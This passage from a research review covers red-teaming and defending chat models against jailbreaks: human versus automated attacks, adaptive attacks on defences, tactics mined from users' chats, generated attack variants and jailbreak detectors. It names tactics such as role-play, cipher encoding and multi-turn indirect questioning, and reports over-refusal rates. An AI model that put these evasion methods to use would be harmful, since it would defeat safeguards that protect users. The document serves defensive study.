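In 2024, automated attacks were reported to have success rates near zero against several defences for chat models. Li, Han and colleagues had experienced red-teamers attack four of these defences, all built on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each person had up to 30 minutes to obtain one forbidden behaviour through an ordinary chat window. If the first person had only partial success, a second started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected the result. An attack counted as successful only if both a reviewer and an automated judge accepted it.

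For comparison, the researchers ran six automated attacks on the three defences whose weights were public, and counted a behaviour as obtained if any attack succeeded. People still obtained more behaviours, by 20 to 65 percentage points depending on the defence. The fourth defence, Cygnet, was closed. Its developers had reported that no automated attack succeeded against it, but people obtained 70.4% of the forbidden behaviours from it.

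Automated tests also ranked the defences misleadingly. Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than a related open defence did, but human attackers broke it more often.

The experiment did not test whether training on automated attacks protects against human ones, though its result is often taken as evidence that it does not. Li, Han and colleagues excluded defences trained against a particular attack. The four they chose used more general methods, and their developers had used automated attacks mainly to measure the results. The experiment showed that the robustness measured in those tests did not carry over to human attacks.

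Li, Han and colleagues also advise caution in comparing the human and automated success rates, because the attackers worked under different conditions. All six programs made their attempt in a single message, while people could hold a conversation, and 92% of the people's successes took more than one turn. Conversation may explain much of the gap, and a program that could also converse might have closed some of it. However, two of the programs had the advantage of access to the model's internals, which the red-teamers lacked.

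Successful human attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence, and the defences that people broke less often did not reliably take longer to break. These averages leave out failed attempts and can't exceed the 30-minute limit, so they are not comparable with Ziegler and colleagues' minutes per success.

The AttentionSwitch comparison comes closer to directly testing training on automated attacks. In it, this training protected against human-written jailbreaks no better than training on plain requests did. But those jailbreaks were a fixed set of prompts, so the comparison didn't include people trying again after the defended model refused.

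### Fixed lists and attackers who adapt

Testing on a fixed list measures how often a model refuses prompts that someone has already written, but an attacker needs only one success and can choose what to try next. On DeepSeek with the version of AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests, 6.5% of prompts across the nine kinds get through, so an attacker who drew from them at random would need about 15 tries on average to succeed once. With the version trained on human-written jailbreaks, 2.5% get through, and the attacker would need about 40 tries. Training on the jailbreaks would make the attack take more work, much as it did for the people who attacked the injury classifier.

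Real attackers change the attempts that came close and drop the rest, rather than drawing at random from a fixed list of prompts. Their later attempts are therefore more likely to work than their earlier ones. They may also write prompts that resemble nothing on the list. A defence can do well on a fixed list because it blocks the particular prompts that worked on older models, while small variations on them still succeed.

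Obidov and colleagues measured part of this effect. In the comparison of training attacks, all the attacks seem to have been prepared in advance against the undefended models, since the undefended scores are identical to those in a separate adaptive test. In the adaptive test, the researchers ran GCG and PAIR again, this time directly against the defended models. They did so only for AttentionSwitch trained on plain requests. The table shows the share of attacks refused, averaged over the five chat models:

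| Attack | No defence | Defended, fixed attacks | Defended, attacks aimed at the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 95.6% | 88.9% |
| PAIR | 48.9% | 93.8% | 81.5% |

The defence still helped, but PAIR succeeded 18.5% of the time, three times the 6.2% measured with the fixed list. The difference was larger for Llama 3.1. The undefended model refused 71.5% of PAIR's attacks, while the defended model refused 98.3% of the fixed attacks but only 78.3% of those aimed at it. Three quarters of the apparent gain came from testing with attacks prepared for a different model.

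GCG and PAIR are also general-purpose programs, and someone who knew how AttentionSwitch works might do better than either. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tailored their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although attack success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations.

This makes the small advantage of human-written training attacks hard to interpret. On the fixed list, the version trained on them scored 1.9 points better than the version trained on plain requests. When two of the attack programs were aimed at the defence, the version trained on plain requests did about 9.5 points worse on those attacks, a drop five times as large as that advantage. Obidov and colleagues did not run the adaptive test on the version trained on human-written jailbreaks, so it might have lost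 less, or its advantage might have disappeared.

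## Extending human-written attacks with generated examples

Human-written attacks are expensive, so developers often have a language model produce more of them. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, used GPT-3 to reword the handwritten attacks on their injury classifier. A generated example may be only a variation on an existing attack, such as the same role-play with a different harmful request. It may also be a new kind of attack that succeeds for a different reason.

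New wordings of a known attack can teach a model to handle it in more forms, but only new kinds of attack can cover weaknesses the original writers never thought of. In the invented example with four phenomena, a generator that learned from the fooling examples would write more of A, B and C, and would produce D only by luck. The distinction isn't always clear. If people had hidden their requests with a Caesar cipher, a generated attack in Morse code could count as a new wording or a new kind of attack.

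### Generating questions from human examples

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* starts from the 30,000 adversarial training questions of *Beat the AI*. The researchers used these and 10,000 SQuAD questions to train a model, BART, to write a question when given a passage and an answer. Another model then picked out possible answers in SQuAD passages, and BART wrote questions to fit them.

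BART often failed when generating complicated questions. For a passage in which John Simm plays the Master, a villain in *Doctor Who*, one version generated a question about who had replaced Simm as the Tenth Doctor. When BART was trained only on adversarial questions, 23 of 30 sampled questions were valid, compared with 28 of 30 when it was also trained on SQuAD.

To remove such mistakes, the researchers trained six copies of a question-answering model from different random starting points and had each copy answer every generated question. They kept the proposed answer if at least five copies agreed with it, and replaced it if at least two copies agreed on another answer. They discarded the remaining questions. They also dropped proposed answers that the first model was unsure about. For a RoBERTa model trained only on generated questions, this cleaning raised exact match on the questions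 written against RoBERTa from 25.2 to 36.0. A model trained on SQuAD and the human-written adversarial questions scored 43.4.

The cleaning also limits what a model can learn from the generated questions. It keeps a question only if existing models already give the same answer, so it tends to remove the hardest questions, which earned human writers a bonus.

### How much of the human effect survives

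An earlier step of the same project shows how much of the effect of human adversarial questions can be reproduced with generated ones. The researchers trained one generator on 10,000 SQuAD questions and each of the others on the 10,000 questions written against a particular model. Each generator produced about 87,600 questions, and the researchers trained RoBERTa on each set without cleaning it. The table compares the resulting transfer gains in exact match with those from the human questions in *Beat the AI*.

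| Test | Human questions against BiDAF | Generated from these | Human questions against RoBERTa | Generated from these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written against BiDAF | +10.3 | +4.3 | +3.7 | −4.5 |
| Questions written against BERT | +19.2 | +10.7 | +17.6 | +4.8 |
| Questions written against RoBERTa | +18.0 | +8.1 | +19.2 | +6.7 |
| SQuAD | −3.8 | −2.1 | −12.4 | −5.8 |

The generated questions have the same effect, but weaker. They produce about half the gains of the human questions written to fool BiDAF, and a third or less of the gains of those written to fool RoBERTa, although each generated set is almost nine times as large as the human one. They also cause about half the loss on SQuAD. Wrong answers explain some of the shortfall, since about 30% of the questions in both samples were invalid. But nothing in the table suggests that the generators added a kind of difficulty that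 the human questions lacked.

### A trial with new human attackers

For the final models, the researchers trained RoBERTa first on 314,811 cleaned generated questions and then on SQuAD and the human-written adversarial questions. They also trained a version that added 1.5 million generated questions about other Wikipedia passages.

They then ran a randomized trial on Dynabench. Each crowdworker was assigned one of four models, without knowing which, and earned $0.20 per question plus $0.50 for each valid question that fooled the model. Each could write up to 50 questions, and an expert checked the successful ones. The researchers averaged the success rates of individual writers, so prolific writers did not count for more.

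| Training data | Exact match on questions against RoBERTa | Mean exact match on five other datasets | New questions that fooled the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 15.8 | 42.3 | 20.7% |
| The same, plus human adversarial questions | 41.7 | 47.1 | 17.6% |
| The same, plus generated questions | 46.7 | 48.8 | 8.8% |
| The same, plus 1.5 million more | 46.8 | 49.6 | 12.3% |

Which data helped more depends on how robustness is measured. On the fixed test, the human questions added 25.9 points and the generated ones only 5.0. Against live attackers, the human questions lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points and the generated ones by a further 8.8. The fixed test probably exaggerates the gain from the human questions, because it consists of questions that fooled models trained on SQuAD. In the live trial, attackers aimed their questions at the model being tested.

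The trial is therefore good evidence that adding generated examples to human-written attacks can make a model harder to fool. It is weaker evidence of transfer, because the attackers were again crowdworkers writing questions for a bonus. The trial also compared only one trained copy of each model, so the difference between 8.8% and 12.3% may be chance, but the extra 1.5 million generated questions evidently did not help much.

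The five datasets in the table are NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The generated questions improved scores on nine of the 12 datasets in the 2019 competition. SQuAD, one of the 12, supplied much of the training data, so the gain there doesn't show improvement on unfamiliar text. With the 1.5 million extra questions, exact match rose by 8.1 points on SearchQA and fell by 4.6 on TriviaQA. The project didn't train a final model on the same number of generated questions in the ordinary SQuAD style, so some of these gains may not be due to the adversarial source.

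### Suggestions for human writers

In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues object that purely generated data limits variety because no person adds anything to it. They gave crowdworkers a generator that suggested questions on request, which the crowdworkers could accept, edit or ignore. In some settings, software also proposed the answer. Each setting produced 2,000 training questions, as many as unassisted crowdworkers had supplied.

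Without the assistant, writers fooled the model with 1.86% of their questions and needed about 81 minutes per success. When the assistant was trained on adversarial questions and showed writers the suggestions that the model answered worst, they fooled the model with 9.46% of their questions and needed about 11 minutes per success.

The effect on training was mixed. In the best setting for difficult questions, F1 rose from 34.2 to 40.3 on questions written to fool BERT and from 26.9 to 30.7 on questions written to fool RoBERTa. It fell from 53.0 to 49.7 on questions written to fool BiDAF, and the average across the competition's datasets fell from 58.8 to 55.9. None of the 15 settings that combined an assistant with a model to fool beat the unassisted writers on that average.

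Much of the gain on difficult questions probably came from the earlier human-written questions used to train the generator, which belong to the same collections as the test questions. When the generator was trained only on SQuAD, models trained on the questions it helped write scored lower on all three adversarial sets than models trained on questions written without an assistant. The suggestions seem to have helped writers reuse earlier writers' ideas more than come up with new ones.

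A higher rate of fooling the model was not a sign of better training data either. The setting with the best scores on difficult questions showed writers the generator's most likely suggestions, and only 5.63% of its questions fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues had similarly found that questions that fooled the model added little to the full set of attempts.

### Tactics taken from users' chats

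Users of chat models are another source of human-written attacks, because many try, unpaid, to get around a model's refusals. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes a dataset built from such attempts. The researchers found about 16,850 harmful prompts in two public collections of chats and read some 200 of them to define 35 tactics, such as assigning the model a role. They then used GPT-4 to search all the prompts for these and other tactics, and found about 5,700 distinct tactics.

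To produce training data, the researchers had GPT-4 write plain harmful requests, then had language models rewrite these as jailbreaks using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. They also made harmless counterparts for both the plain requests and the jailbreaks. The full dataset has 262,000 prompts with replies. For their main experiment, they used 50,000 of each of the four types.

They added these examples to general training data for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. They had removed the refusals from the general data, so the starting model refused little. All figures are percentages:

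| Safety examples added | WildTeaming's own attacks that succeeded | Jailbreaks from another collection that succeeded | Plain harmful requests answered | Harmless jailbreak-style requests refused | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0 | 66.0 | 59.1 | 0.8 | 8.4 |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 57.5 | 43.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 6.4 |
| Jailbreak-style, harmful only | 1.0 | 44.3 | 32.1 | 54.8 | 7.2 |
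| Jailbreak-style, harmful and harmless | 2.5 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| All four types | 1.7 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 8.8 |

The other collection, Do Anything Now, contains jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online. With harmless examples included in both cases, training on jailbreaks instead of plain requests gives a transfer gain of

T = 43.7 − 16.0 = +27.7 points.

That gain is far larger than the 1.7 points that human-written jailbreaks added against automated attacks in Obidov and colleagues' experiments. Their chat models could already refuse, while this Llama 2 model had to learn refusal from the new data. The gain also depends on the test. On a set of simple jailbreak templates, the two versions refused almost the same share, 80.0% and 79.8%.

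Without harmless jailbreak-style examples in its training data, the model refused more than half of the harmless requests written in that style but still answered a third of the plain harmful ones. It had apparently learned to react to the form of a jailbreak. Adding the harmless examples almost eliminated the unnecessary refusals and also made the model much more resistant to the outside jailbreaks, perhaps because it now had to judge the request itself. XSTest would not have revealed the problem, since the model trained without the harmless examples did better on it than the starting model.

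WildTeaming mostly creates new combinations of tactics that people had already used. This gives a model far broader coverage than a few hundred paid attacks would, but tactics missing from the chats are likely to be missing from the training data. The outside jailbreaks may not have been entirely new to the model either, since they circulated publicly and some of the users may have pasted them into their chats. The researchers did not train a model on the original user prompts alone, so the experiment can't show how much the rewriting added.

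### Variants of a few observed attacks

A developer could also wait for a new jailbreak to appear and then quickly train against variations of it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six attack strategies, most of which use a program or another language model to produce the prompts. For each strategy, a language model saw a successful example, summarized how it worked and wrote 1,000 similar attacks with other harmful goals. The researchers then trained a filter on these generated attacks.

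With one observed example per strategy, the best method reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on new attacks of the same form and by 93.6% on altered forms. In a further test across both kinds, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the filter had trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, compared with about 1.3% when it had trained on 1,000 variants per strategy. Both training sets were the same size, so the improvement came from the variety of the examples.

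The altered forms that Peng and colleagues call "out-of-distribution" are all variations on strategies in the filter's training data. One strategy hid requests with a Caesar cipher or number codes in training and with Morse code in the test. Another disguised them as a table or a Python script in training and as an unfinished paragraph in the test. The experiment shows that generated variants help a filter recognise a known strategy in a new form. Unlike a held-out-family test, it doesn't test a strategy the developer has seen no examples of.

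The researchers set the filter's threshold to keep its original refusal rate, and refusals of everyday user requests rose only slightly in the test. But those requests included few ciphers or elaborate role-plays, so the filter could still block many harmless prompts of those kinds. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) uses a more demanding design. It trains on generated attacks, tests on harmful prompts from other collections, and counts refusals on both XSTest and WildTeaming's harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

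### Generators that look for new strategies

More recent projects use a generator to invent attack strategies, and retrain the defending model in the process. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, had GPT-4o extract attack strategies from ten research papers and gave them to a second language model. That model attacked a chat model protected by circuit breakers, examined its failed attempts, and revised its strategies or proposed others. The researchers then trained the chat model to refuse the successful attacks.

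In the first round, the attacker succeeded 73% of the time, and retraining eventually brought its success rate down to 7%. The paper calls the test attacks unseen because they used new harmful goals and prompts. But they came from the same generator as the training attacks, so the result mainly measures resistance to that generator.

Between rounds, fictional scenarios and role-play fell from about 25% of the successful attacks to less than 5%, while neutral technical language and indirect questions each rose to more than a fifth. This resembles the invented example, in which retraining on C left B as the largest source of examples that fooled the model. Academic framing and indirect language were already common in the first round, so most of the change looks like a shift among known strategies. Wang and colleagues do give one case that is more original, a series of indirect technical questions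 that resembles attacks spread over several turns, which none of the ten papers had described.

They also included XSTest in the training data to discourage unnecessary refusals. That is sensible, but a low refusal rate on XSTest would then be weak evidence that the model answers other harmless requests.

It is hard to show that a generator has found a new kind of attack. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trains an attacker and a defender together and compares the attacks with those of an attacker trained alone. GPT-4o assigned about 250 attacks from each attacker to WildTeaming's 35 original tactics, with one tactic per attack. The jointly trained attacker used a wider spread of tactics, which the paper presents as evidence of "genuinely novel" strategies. But GPT-4o had to choose from tactics that people had already defined,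 so the test can show that an attacker uses more of the known tactics but can't identify a new one.

A defence can also avoid having to invent attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support* directly simulates the internal activity of a jailbroken model, without any information about how someone would write the jailbreak.

### Attacks that appeared after the training data

Testing a detector on attacks that appeared after its training data was collected avoids having to decide what counts as a new kind of attack. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 human-written jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

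The detector still caught most of the later jailbreaks, which suggests that attackers reused many ideas. However, this result probably overstates how well it handles new attacks. For part of the data, the researchers drew each day's jailbreaks from a public website according to their votes, so a popular old jailbreak could appear again months later. The detector may have missed a much larger share of the jailbreaks that were actually new. The attackers also did not know about the detector and were not trying to get past it.

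Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on newly arrived prompts, using its own judgements as labels. This lowered the false negative rate from 4% to 0.3%, with the threshold set to block 0.1% of harmless requests in both cases, and worked about as well as retraining with human labels. The variety in the new training data came from the later attacks rather than from a generator, and those attacks changed slowly enough for the detector to label most of them correctly.

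Retraining the detector on its own labels fails when an attack is entirely new, because the detector labels the attack harmless and then trains on that wrong label. The researchers therefore built a separate monitor that ignores how a prompt is worded. It replaces the harmful request in a suspected jailbreak with several known harmful questions and checks whether the chat model answers them. When both systems blocked 1% of harmless requests, the monitor missed 4.1% of ordinary jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But the monitor was better at detecting machine-made attacks from GCG and AutoDAN, which were absent from the detector's training data.
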